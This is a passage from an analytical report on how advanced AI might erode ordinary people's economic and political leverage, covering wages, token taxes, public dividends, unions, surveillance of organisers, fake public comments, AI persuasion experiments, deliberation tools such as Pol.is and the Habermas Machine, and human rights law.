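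In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after accounting for remote work and interest rates. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which remote work would not obviously explain. But they report that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) says other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

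Young people in some occupations may therefore already have less bargaining power, but US companies and the US treasury still depend heavily on people's work. Steady wages would not rule out a later fall. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from Korinek and Suh, automation raises wages at first, but they collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income separately from that of other capital, which would show much more directly whether AI was replacing people's work.

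### Votes, savings, new jobs and slow change

Governments already spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and can't strike, yet in most rich democracies ministers are afraid to cut their pensions or health care, because pensioners vote. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) supports this objection more broadly, arguing from evidence from 1920 to 2019 that democracies are sturdier than they look and that most episodes of backsliding ended with democracy surviving. It credits high economic development and competition between parties, which even determined demagogues have found hard to stop.

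This is the best reason to think governments would keep serving people, but it has limits. Workers support pensioners partly because they expect to retire themselves, and they still have the leverage to defend the elections that both groups rely on. Most of the rich democracies of the past century grew rich through their people's work, so their record can't show whether wealth would protect democracy if machines produced that wealth. The Gulf monarchies show that wealth alone does not create democracy.

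People might instead keep their influence by owning the machines. Someone with shares in AI companies would have an income without a job and would still pay tax. But ownership is now very unequal. The richest tenth of US households own nearly nine-tenths of all household-held shares. Shareholders also have less to withhold than workers do, because shares sold in protest just pass to somebody else. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. That took generations, though, and most of the families stayed comfortable, so owning shares would at least delay people's loss of influence.

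New work has also followed every earlier wave of automation. If the chips and electricity that AI needs stay scarce, companies will use them where AI has the greatest advantage and leave other tasks to people. But this does not guarantee good wages. If an AI agent can do a clerk's job for $2 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a clerk more. New jobs may also take a long time to bring higher pay. Irwin and colleagues point to Engels' pause, from about 1790 to 1830, when output per worker in Britain grew rapidly but real wages stagnated, and many hand-weavers died before wages recovered.

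Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that AI will spread slowly because reorganising work around a new technology takes much longer than inventing it or building useful products with it. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to end up supervising and controlling AI, which would leave those people with considerable leverage. Large companies and government offices have changed slowly so far, which supports the prediction of slow adoption. But competition might speed up adoption, and the law already favours AI in one respect, since employers must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but not for software. Slow change would help by giving voters time to secure other protections, but it is compatible with gradual disempowerment,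 which would happen slowly anyway.

### Public ownership, dividends and token taxes

If people's wages fell, governments could give them income from AI in other ways, such as through a public fund that owns shares in AI companies or in the economy generally. Norway has by far the largest such fund relative to its population among big democracies. The fund holds $1.7 trillion, and Norway's guideline is to spend about 3% of it each year. That comes to about $9,000 per Norwegian, which would not replace a wage. To pay every American $20,000 a year on the same terms, the United States would need a fund of roughly $230 trillion, more than all its households own today. Such payments would be affordable only if AI made the economy far larger or the government took much of the profit directly.

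Payments that depend on a legislature can be cut when the budget is tight, as happened in Alaska. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that the legislature had to approve the dividend like any other spending. Politicians have argued over its size nearly every year since. Alaskans could vote and sue, and the dividend was very popular, but none of this protected the full amount.

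Giving people shares would make them less dependent on yearly government budgets, but some might not keep their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of businessmen ended up with much of the most valuable property. A scheme for AI would probably need shares that people couldn't sell, at least for many years.

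Irwin and colleagues propose a different source of money, a token tax. AI companies bill customers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and the tax would add a surcharge of, say, 10% to the bill. The government where the customer lives would collect it, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. This would deal with much of the problem of companies booking profits abroad.

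Part of the case for taxing automation is that current taxes encourage it. Suppose an employee costs a company $60,000, including $15,000 in taxes, and an AI system that does the same job costs $50,000. The company saves $10,000 by replacing her, even though she would be cheaper without the tax. But Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. An insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI agents would seem to pay no tax on those agents. The tax might therefore raise money from people chatting with AI at home without reducing companies' incentive to replace workers.

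Collecting the tax would also be difficult. AI companies could under-report tokens, and the same sentence can take different numbers of tokens in different languages. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the count against their own records. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the technical problems with the first two methods. Companies could also avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers, and governments might be able to detect this only by keeping a register of advanced chips.

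Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations, because a tax on operations would raise half as much per answer if a model became twice as efficient. Their 10% surcharge has the same weakness if competition leads companies to pass the saving on to customers, since it would raise half as much when the price halved. A fixed charge per token would avoid this. The United States might also retaliate against countries that taxed its AI companies, as it threatened to do over digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries such as the EU could resist this pressure better than a single country.

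None of these remedies would restore people's leverage by itself, because institutions would be paying since the law requires it, not because they need people. A token tax could even deepen the problem by giving the government a financial interest in more AI use. Irwin and colleagues sensibly want governments to act before they lose the incentive to do so, but a later government can repeal a tax that voters win today.

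Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that remedies might last longer if they give people some control over later decisions, as the vote did for the nineteenth-century poor. The poor had reason to distrust a promise of payments alone. A dividend would be harder to cut if a reduction required a referendum, or if elected representatives of the recipients controlled the fund and could vote its shares in the AI companies. Officials would still have to carry out the result, so governments could also keep people in some of the positions where refusing orders matters most, such as those in the police and election offices.

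Kulveit and colleagues see legal limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the harder companies and governments will try to get around it. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. This view is too bleak about the early stages, when people still have the leverage to win better rules. Their warning about competition between countries is harder to answer. Voters would have more reason to accept the cost of such limits if other countries adopted them too.

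## What would happen to unions, associations and public debate?

Voters can win and defend legal protections only if they can organise. They do most of this through civil society: unions, charities, churches, campaign groups and local associations. These groups give people more leverage by helping them act together. A nurse who walks out alone may lose her job, but 5,000 nurses can close a group of hospitals. Civil society groups also find things out for their members and challenge decisions in court, in the press and through protests. No single victim of Robodebt could have brought the class action that won compensation for hundreds of thousands of people.

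Advanced AI would probably leave people with less leverage to pool in unions and associations, while making research and legal work much cheaper. It could also make public opinion harder to gauge.

### Strikes that stop less work

Employers have long used new technology to defeat strikes. In January 1986 about 5,500 print workers at Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers went on strike. Murdoch dismissed them and moved production to a new plant at Wapping in east London, where journalists could typeset their own articles on computers. The papers kept appearing, and the strike collapsed after a year. But Murdoch still needed journalists to cross the picket line, electricians to run the plant and drivers to deliver the papers. If most of them had refused, the printers might have won.

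With advanced AI, an employer might need far fewer workers. Suppose a company earns £10 million a day, and a strike that stops 80% of its work loses it £8 million a day. If AI agents later do most of the work and a strike stops only 10%, the company loses £1 million a day. Each striker still gives up a full day's pay, but the company loses only an eighth as much as before.

Strikes would remain powerful where a few workers control something that everyone else needs. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed US ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their new contract raised pay by 62% over six years and limited automation that would eliminate jobs. Such workers could also strike on behalf of people who have lost their own leverage. In Sweden, after mechanics at Tesla's workshops walked out in October 2023, dockworkers refused to unload the company's cars and postal workers stopped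 delivering its number plates. Tesla still had not signed a union agreement two years later. Britain and the United States ban most strikes in support of other workers, so unions there would usually need a change in the law first.

Unions can also bargain over AI while employers still need their members. In 2023 Hollywood's film and television writers struck for 148 days and won a contract under which studios can't credit AI as a writer or make writers use it. AI could not yet write a usable series, so the studios had no substitute. Writers would have much less bargaining power if they waited until AI could do their work.

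AI researchers and engineers are among those with the most leverage now. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that they can influence what their companies build, partly because they are scarce and in demand. But Reis notes signs that they now resist military work less than they did when Google's staff opposed Project Maven. They also may not stay scarce, since AI companies are trying hard to automate AI research.

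### Watching the organisers

Before the Flint strike, General Motors paid detective agencies nearly $1 million over about two and a half years, much of it to spy on unions. Each spy could attend only one meeting at a time, whereas an AI system could read every message on a company's chat service and flag people who complain about pay or suddenly start talking to colleagues in other departments. Some employers already try to predict where unions will form. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, the grocery chain owned by Amazon, scored its stores for the risk of unionisation using about two dozen measures, including staff turnover and distance from the nearest union office.

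Governments can watch protesters in the same way. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin protested alone by travelling on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found photographs of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently after face-recognition cameras had identified him. A state can use the same methods to find the few people who are trying to start a movement.

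Surveillance harms organising most in its early stages. A union drive in a warehouse of 500 people may begin with ten who trust one another, and a manager who identifies them can move them to different shifts before anyone else has heard of the union. US law forbids employers to spy on union activity, but workers can complain only if they find out. Organisers can use encrypted messages or meet in person, but they then recruit strangers more slowly. It is hard to say how many campaigns surveillance prevents, because those that never start leave few records.

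### Artificial supporters

Officials and politicians often judge public opinion from the letters and comments they receive, which gives people a reason to fake them. The largest known example is the 2017 US consultation on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Of the nearly 18 million fake comments, a campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million and a 19-year-old student produced about 7.7 million, according to GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. The industry's contractors were supposed to find real supporters, but they collected personal details by offering people gift cards and an e-book of chicken recipes, as described in Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come*. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million, but New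 York's attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, as reported in Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

The security expert Schneier (2021) pointed out that investigators detected this campaign because it was fairly crude, and that AI removes this weakness. In 2019 a Harvard student had already used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to send nearly 1,000 comments to a US government consultation on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

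The best-documented recent case comes from southern California, where in June 2025 the regional air pollution authority considered a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually gets only a handful of comments on a proposal, but more than 20,000 messages opposing this one arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The board rejected the plan. When the authority asked a small sample of the senders whether they had written, five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about it. These details come from the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). CiviClick's chief executive said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign and suggested that the three people might have forgotten.

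A later opinion article, the Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), treats all the messages as fake, which five replies can't establish. Even if the replies came from a random sample, the true share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With 400 such replies, the authority could have estimated the share to within five percentage points. It is also unclear whether the messages changed the result. The board voted 7–5, and Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* reports that the consultant who ran the campaign claimed CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". But consultants have an interest in claiming credit, and almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan.

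Two disputes in 2026 involved suspected fake public comments, though no one has shown that AI was used in either. In Ohio, a developer found at least 34 comments against its solar farm from people who had apparently given false names or addresses. A reporter could match only one of the names to the town given, according to Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026). PV Tech's *Rejected 94MW Ohio solar project 'raises serious questions' about process* (2026) reports that the state board refused permission in March, citing "consistent and substantial opposition", and acknowledged that the parties disputed whether some comments were genuine. The board also relied on a township's vote against the project, so the suspect comments may not have changed the outcome. In New Mexico, residents said their names had appeared without permission on letters supporting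 a data centre. The state knew of about 42 suspect comments among more than 17,500, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

A public consultation can show a large comment count without receiving many comments. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's main consultation website, could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one consultation and raised its count from 310 to more than a million by the next day. They also found that a consultation on research grants had received about 164,000 comments, not the 500,000 that journalists had reported.

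The recent evidence that people fake names and numbers is clearer than the evidence that AI fakes opinions, so officials need to check who sent a comment, whether or not AI wrote it. New Mexico now emails the address given with a comment so that the address's owner can report the comment if they did not send it. This helps when someone uses a real person's address, but a fraudster who invents a person can also invent an address. Requiring proof of identity would be more reliable, but it would deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a worker reporting her employer's pollution.

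Agencies could also pay less attention to the number of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law requires agencies to consider the substance of comments, but not how many they receive. Focusing on substance protects technical decisions fairly well, but it is less help to people whose main argument is how many of them there are. Elected boards will also care about numbers whatever the law says. An agency that wants to know what the public thinks would do better to survey a random sample.

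### Can AI change people's minds?

AI might also change what real people think. In 2024 Summerfield and colleagues concluded from the available trials that language models wrote political messages about as persuasively as humans, and that tailoring a message to its reader made no significant difference. They expected conversation to be more persuasive than single messages.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or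 an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had strong incentives. All but the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
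|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations in which the persuader made more factual claims changed opinions more. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. If that holds outside the experiment, whoever can produce the most claims will have an advantage in public debate, whether or not the claims are true.

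In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised about 21 pence more per person and professional fundraisers about 7 pence more.

These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

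The researchers did not measure votes, so none of this shows that AI can swing an election. Someone can change their mind about a policy and still vote for their usual party. The participants were also paid to chat with strangers, whereas voters can ignore a campaign's messages and hear from its rivals. If a campaign persuaded one voter in 50 to have a conversation like those in the study, average agreement with the policy across the electorate would rise by about a quarter of a point (12.9 ÷ 50). That rise would shrink to about 0.04 points after ten months if the effect faded at the same rate as in the study.

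Chatbots that people already use every day could reach many more voters, and reach them repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying AI could influence debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. This seems a more serious risk than a campaign's own chatbot, because people choose to consult everyday chatbots and may trust them. Repetition might make the effects last longer, but the experiments did not test that.

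### Lawyers and researchers for people who can't afford them

The same technology could help small groups. A residents' association that objects to an incinerator may have to respond to a 900-page environmental report within six weeks. It used to need a consultant or a retired engineer with time to read it. An AI agent could find the weak points in the noise calculations, draft requests for missing documents and explain which objections the law allows. Public debate tends to favour people who know the right vocabulary. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), the linguist Serge Sharoff suggests that AI could help others turn their own experience into arguments that officials will recognise.

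AI still makes mistakes that amateurs would struggle to catch. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on fake court cases generated by ChatGPT, and a residents' association would be even less likely to notice such errors. But imperfect help can still be worth having for groups that would otherwise have none.

More people may already be using AI to complain. In *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, Chen (2026) argues that ordinary people using AI caused a fivefold rise in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. That explanation needs better evidence, since credit-repair companies also file complaints in bulk.

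Companies and governments can use AI too, so it will not necessarily help small groups catch up with their opponents. It helps most when a group had no competent advice before, because one good legal letter can stop an unlawful decision, while later letters add less and less. But courts can hear only so many cases. If AI makes it easy to sue, governments may respond by raising fees or tightening limits on who can bring a case, which would hurt people with good cases.

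AI could also reduce associations' need for members. The political scientist Theda Skocpol has described how, from the 1960s, American civic life shifted from large federations with local branches to professional advocacy groups that asked supporters for little except money. A campaign director with 100 AI agents could produce more research than a national network of volunteers. But volunteers can also fill a town hall, call a boycott and persuade their neighbours to vote. An organisation that gave up its members to become more efficient would lose the collective leverage it was set up to provide.

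### Mapping opinions with Pol.is

AI might also let more people take part in decisions directly. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to combine mass participation, equality and careful discussion. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require them to think about the question. In a citizens' assembly, 100 people can discuss it carefully, but everyone else is left out. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, ask whether AI could make it easier to combine all three.

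Pol.is, an open-source website for large consultations, uses fairly simple machine learning. Participants write short statements, such as "Uber drivers should have the same insurance as taxi drivers", and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements by others. They can't reply to one another, which removes most of the opportunity for insults. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into groups. It then looks for statements that every group supports.

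To do so, it multiplies together the shares of each group that agree, after a small correction for statements with few votes. Suppose 80 participants belong to one group and 20 to another. If 76 people in the large group and 2 in the small one agree with a statement, it has 78% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. If 56 and 14 people agree with a different statement, it has 70% support but scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The less popular statement ranks much higher because a high score requires support from both groups.

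In 2015 Taiwan's government used Pol.is in a consultation about Uber, and its later rules included some of the points that supporters and opponents had agreed on. But participants volunteer, so the groups may not resemble the population, and a campaign with enough false accounts could create a group of its own. Pol.is also works only with votes, and Tessler and colleagues point out that such tools can't do much with the reasons people give.

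Large consultations also have to choose which statements each participant sees, because nobody can read thousands of them. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, argue that this choice should follow a published rule that anyone can check, rather than an opaque ranking model. In their simulations, which included no real voters, a coordinated group that flooded the debate with similar arguments cut the share of available reasons that voters saw from 81% to 34%. A rule that gave less weight to prolific authors offered limited protection, keeping the share at 44%.

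### Drafting common ground with the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works with the reasons people give for their views. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank them. The system then simulates an election, in which a draft wins if a majority would prefer it to each of the others in a head-to-head comparison. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system revises it by the same process.

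Tessler and colleagues published the main experiment in 2024. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) reports that it involved 5,734 UK residents. More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first drafts gave the minority's views weight roughly in proportion to its size, and the revised drafts gave them somewhat more.

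The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with a sample that matched the UK population. Groups of four or five people met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and spent about 15 minutes on each of nine questions, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026). The results were similar, but no decision depended on them. People may compromise less readily when the statement will determine, for example, whether a road goes past their house.

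Later research has focused more on whether people are willing to take part than on the machine itself. Sharoff describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion when they learned that AI would help run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. The study did not show them what such a system could produce, so experience might change their minds. If it didn't, AI-run assemblies would over-represent people who like AI.

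Critics also question whether the machine should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think discussion should do so. A system that rewards agreement may favour vague statements that nobody minds, when a minister would learn more from an honest account of the disagreement. Syed and colleagues accept that the machine finds common ground, but say that no binding process should use a mediator whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, just as nobody should accept a vote count that can't be audited. Letting participants vote on the final statement answers part of this objection, but it doesn't show them which drafts the machine discarded.

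### AI delegates that speak for a citizen

AI can summarise thousands of opinions, but people still have to write theirs, read the results and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies people's limited attention as the remaining obstacle and explores AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. A nurse on night shifts could tell her representative what she thinks about a new bus route, let it debate with her neighbours' representatives and read a short report at the weekend.

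A digital twin might predict her vote in a referendum, but a delegate would also have to respond to arguments she had never considered. It might accept a higher fare in exchange for a later bus, a trade she might refuse. If other delegates were as persuasive as the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, they could sway hers with a flood of claims that she would have ignored. If most delegates ran on the same company's model, they would share its biases.

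AI delegates would be safer if they could gather information and propose compromises but needed their user's approval to agree to anything, though this would take up some of the attention they are meant to save. Alternatively, people could keep representing one another. Pournaras and colleagues describe research on using AI to help someone find a person with similar views to vote on their behalf. The user could then question that person, and a human delegate who has to live with the result has more reason to think about it than software does.

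### Who sets the question, and does anyone have to listen?

These tools can let more people speak without giving them more power. Much depends on who chooses the question, who controls the software and whether anyone has to act on the answer:

| Tool | Who sets the question? | Who controls the software? | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pol.is | The organiser chooses the topic, and participants write the statements | Whoever runs the consultation, though outsiders can read the code | Only if a government commits itself |
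| Habermas Machine | The researchers did in 2023, using participants' ratings of what mattered | Google DeepMind in the experiments, or an organiser who builds a version | No |
| AI delegates | Whoever runs the forum | Usually the company that supplies the model | Only if the law lets them vote or agree to terms |

A government could ask people how a new airport should look without asking whether to build it. Participants could resist this if they could add their own questions, as Pol.is partly allows. Control of the software is harder to share, but organisers could publish the votes and drafts, run the same opinions through several companies' models and let opponents of the policy check the results.

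Binding results are rarer, and governments don't need AI to offer them. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion. The government called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020. Macron rejected three immediately, and the government later weakened or dropped many of the rest. AI could have let the convention hear from millions of people, but Macron would still have been free to ignore them.

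## Which human rights are at stake, and what does existing law require?

Macron broke a promise when he dropped proposals from France's citizens' climate convention, but he almost certainly did not violate anybody's human rights. International law gives people a right to take part in public affairs without obliging governments to do what they ask. It sets more definite requirements for surveillance, court hearings and welfare payments, which AI could also affect.

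### The two covenants

Most of the relevant law comes from two treaties that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1966, in resolution 2200 (XXI). The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the "civil covenant") protects rights such as free speech and voting. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (the "economic covenant") covers work, social security, health and schooling. A committee of independent experts monitors each treaty and publishes "general comments" on what the text means. The comments are not binding, but courts often rely on them.

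More than 170 states have joined each covenant, but the two countries with the most AI computing power have each ratified only one. The United States has ratified the civil covenant but only signed the economic one, while China has done the reverse. An American who loses her job to AI therefore can't rely on the economic covenant's right to social security, and a Chinese citizen can't rely on the civil covenant's right to vote in genuine elections.

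In the table below, C14 means Article 14 of the civil covenant and E9 means Article 9 of the economic covenant.

| Change | Rights it affects | What the law clearly requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies replace employees with AI agents | Work (E6), unions and strikes (E8, C22) | States must work towards full employment and let people organise | Whether a strike still costs the employer anything |
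| AI decides benefit claims | Social security (E9), fair hearing (C14), effective remedy (C2) | Claimants must be able to go to an independent tribunal | Whether any official has to be human |
| Police and employers use AI to watch people | Privacy (C17), expression (C19), assembly (C21), association (C22) | Surveillance needs a legal basis and a strong enough reason | How much surveillance is too much |
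| AI floods consultations or sways voters | Expression (C19), public participation (C25) | Voters must be free to form their own opinions | When persuasion becomes manipulation |
| A few people use AI to seize power | Public participation (C25) | Genuine elections must decide who governs | Who could enforce this afterwards |
| Ministers leave decisions to AI | Public participation (C25) | Elected representatives must really govern | How much they may delegate |
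| Most people lose their wages | Social security (E9), living standards (E11) | States must use the resources they have to support people | How heavily they must tax AI companies |

### Duties and limits

Lawyers usually say that states must respect, protect and fulfil rights. A government respects the right to join a union by not jailing organisers, protects it by stopping employers from sacking them, and fulfils it by providing labour courts that work. A state can therefore breach the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights by letting employers spy on union meetings, even if no official spies. The covenant also entitles victims to an effective remedy, which means that a competent authority must examine the violation, stop it and repair the harm.

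Governments may limit most civil rights if the limit passes three tests. Legality requires a public law clear enough for people to know what officials may do. Necessity requires a permitted aim, such as public safety, that milder measures would not achieve. Proportionality requires the benefit to justify the harm to the right. The civil covenant mentions only law and necessity, but its committee interprets it as also requiring proportionality.

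The European Court of Human Rights applied similar tests, under a separate European treaty, in the case of Nikolay Glukhin, the protester whom Moscow police apparently traced with face recognition. In 2023 it ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free speech. The court strongly doubted that Russian law set clear enough limits on the technology, and it saw no pressing need to use face recognition against a peaceful protester accused of a minor offence. By then Russia had left the treaty and was refusing to carry out new rulings.

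Judges applying the same tests have reached different conclusions about welfare databases. India's Aadhaar system holds the fingerprints and iris scans of more than 1.2 billion people, who need it to claim benefits. Alston (2019), in *Extreme poverty and human rights*, reports that India's Supreme Court largely upheld the system in 2018 and considered the loss of privacy minimal. In Kenya, the High Court let a similar scheme continue only if people could refuse to register and still get services. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from many agencies to flag possible welfare fraud. The court accepted preventing fraud as a legitimate aim but objected that outsiders could not check how the system assessed people.

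In an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", a government may suspend some civil rights as far as the situation strictly requires. It may suspend the rights to protest, to associate and to take part in public affairs, but never the ban on torture. Someone planning an AI-enabled coup would therefore have an obvious reason to declare an emergency. The officials best placed to resist might have little legal protection if they went on strike, because the economic covenant lets states restrict strikes by soldiers, police and civil servants.

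Most economic rights depend on what a country can afford. The economic covenant requires each state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" to achieve these rights in full over time, which lawyers call progressive realisation. Chad does not breach the covenant merely because its pensions are smaller than Norway's. But the committee that monitors the covenant says some duties apply at once. Governments must not discriminate, and they must make every effort to provide a basic minimum of food, shelter and health care. They also need strong reasons for any deliberate step backwards, such as a deep cut in benefits.

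### A state that replaces its welfare officials

If a government dismissed all 30,000 of its benefits officers and let AI decide every claim, neither covenant would forbid it. Article 25 of the civil covenant gives citizens equal access to public service jobs, but abolishing the jobs for everyone does not violate that equality. The UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 25* (1996) notes that secure jobs help to free officials from political pressure, which is a good reason to keep some officials but does not oblige a state to employ any.

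Benefit claimants have much stronger protection. The government would need a law that authorised the system and the data it used, and the government could not exclude people who qualified. The Human Rights Committee also treats social security disputes as cases that require a fair hearing, so a claimant could demand that an independent tribunal consider her case, however accurate the AI was on average.

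The covenant does not say that the tribunal's members must be human, presumably because nobody considered an alternative in 1966. An AI tribunal supplied and controlled by the welfare ministry would clearly not be independent. One controlled by the courts might satisfy the covenant, unless judges decide that a fair hearing requires a person to listen.

Philip Alston, an independent expert serving as the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, found that many governments had neglected even the basic requirement of legality. One of his examples was Robodebt, which the Australian government stopped using about a month after his report. He pointed out that introducing a system without a law authorising it also deprives legislators and the public of a chance to debate it.

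More broadly, Alston complained that digital systems had reversed the relationship between state and citizen. A state that recognises a right to social security has to answer to people who don't receive it. Under many of the new systems, people instead had to keep proving that they deserved help, often online. In the United Kingdom in 2019, 11.9 million people, or 22% of the population, lacked the digital skills needed for daily life. Alston recommended that claimants always have a genuine non-digital option and that the people who will use a system help design it.

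Some of Alston's objections apply mainly to crude software, such as systems that penalised people for missing an appointment without asking why. Advanced AI could ask, and could explain a form by telephone to someone who has never used a computer. But better AI would not solve his privacy objection, that poor people have to give up their data to get money they need to live on. It could make the privacy problem worse, because a more capable system can infer more from the same bank records.

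Alston based his report on visits to two countries and about 60 submissions from governments, campaigners and academics, so it shows that these problems exist but not how common they are. He admitted that he concentrated on risks, and explained that many others were promoting the benefits. He wanted governments to use technology to raise poor people's living standards rather than to hunt for fraud, and complained that hardly anyone had explored how.

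### A country that loses most paid work but keeps its vote

Suppose AI reduces the share of adults in paid work from 60% to 10%, while elections remain free and fair. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone a right to "the opportunity to gain his living by work" and requires states to pursue full employment through training and economic policy. The committee that monitors the covenant says this does not entitle anyone to a job. A government that seriously tried to create work and failed would probably not breach the article, but one that did nothing would.

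It is less clear whether the government would have to restrict AI to save jobs. Article 15 gives everyone a right to benefit from scientific progress, so a ban that kept people in dull jobs and made medicine more expensive could also raise a human rights problem. The covenant leaves this choice largely to governments.

The law is firmer about income. People without work would have a right to social security and to adequate food, clothing and housing. Article 11 also refers to "the continuous improvement of living conditions", so a government could not easily defend leaving people much poorer while the economy grew fast.

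A finance minister might still claim that the government couldn't afford to support them. Suppose national income doubles from 100 to 200, but tax revenue falls from 30 to 25 because the government taxes wages more heavily than AI profits. The minister could say that only 25 is available, but taxing national income at 20% would raise 40. The committee says in its general comments that states may need to raise money through progressive taxes, and that cutting company taxes only to attract investors is inconsistent with the covenant. But neither the covenant nor the committee sets a tax rate, so people would still have to win the argument for a higher one in parliament or in court.

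The right to vote raises the hardest problem. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through representatives, and to vote in genuine elections with equal votes. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that people must have an "effective opportunity" to use these rights. It also recognises that citizens exert influence by debating and organising, and that states support this by protecting free speech, assembly and association, but it does not say that anyone has to listen to them.

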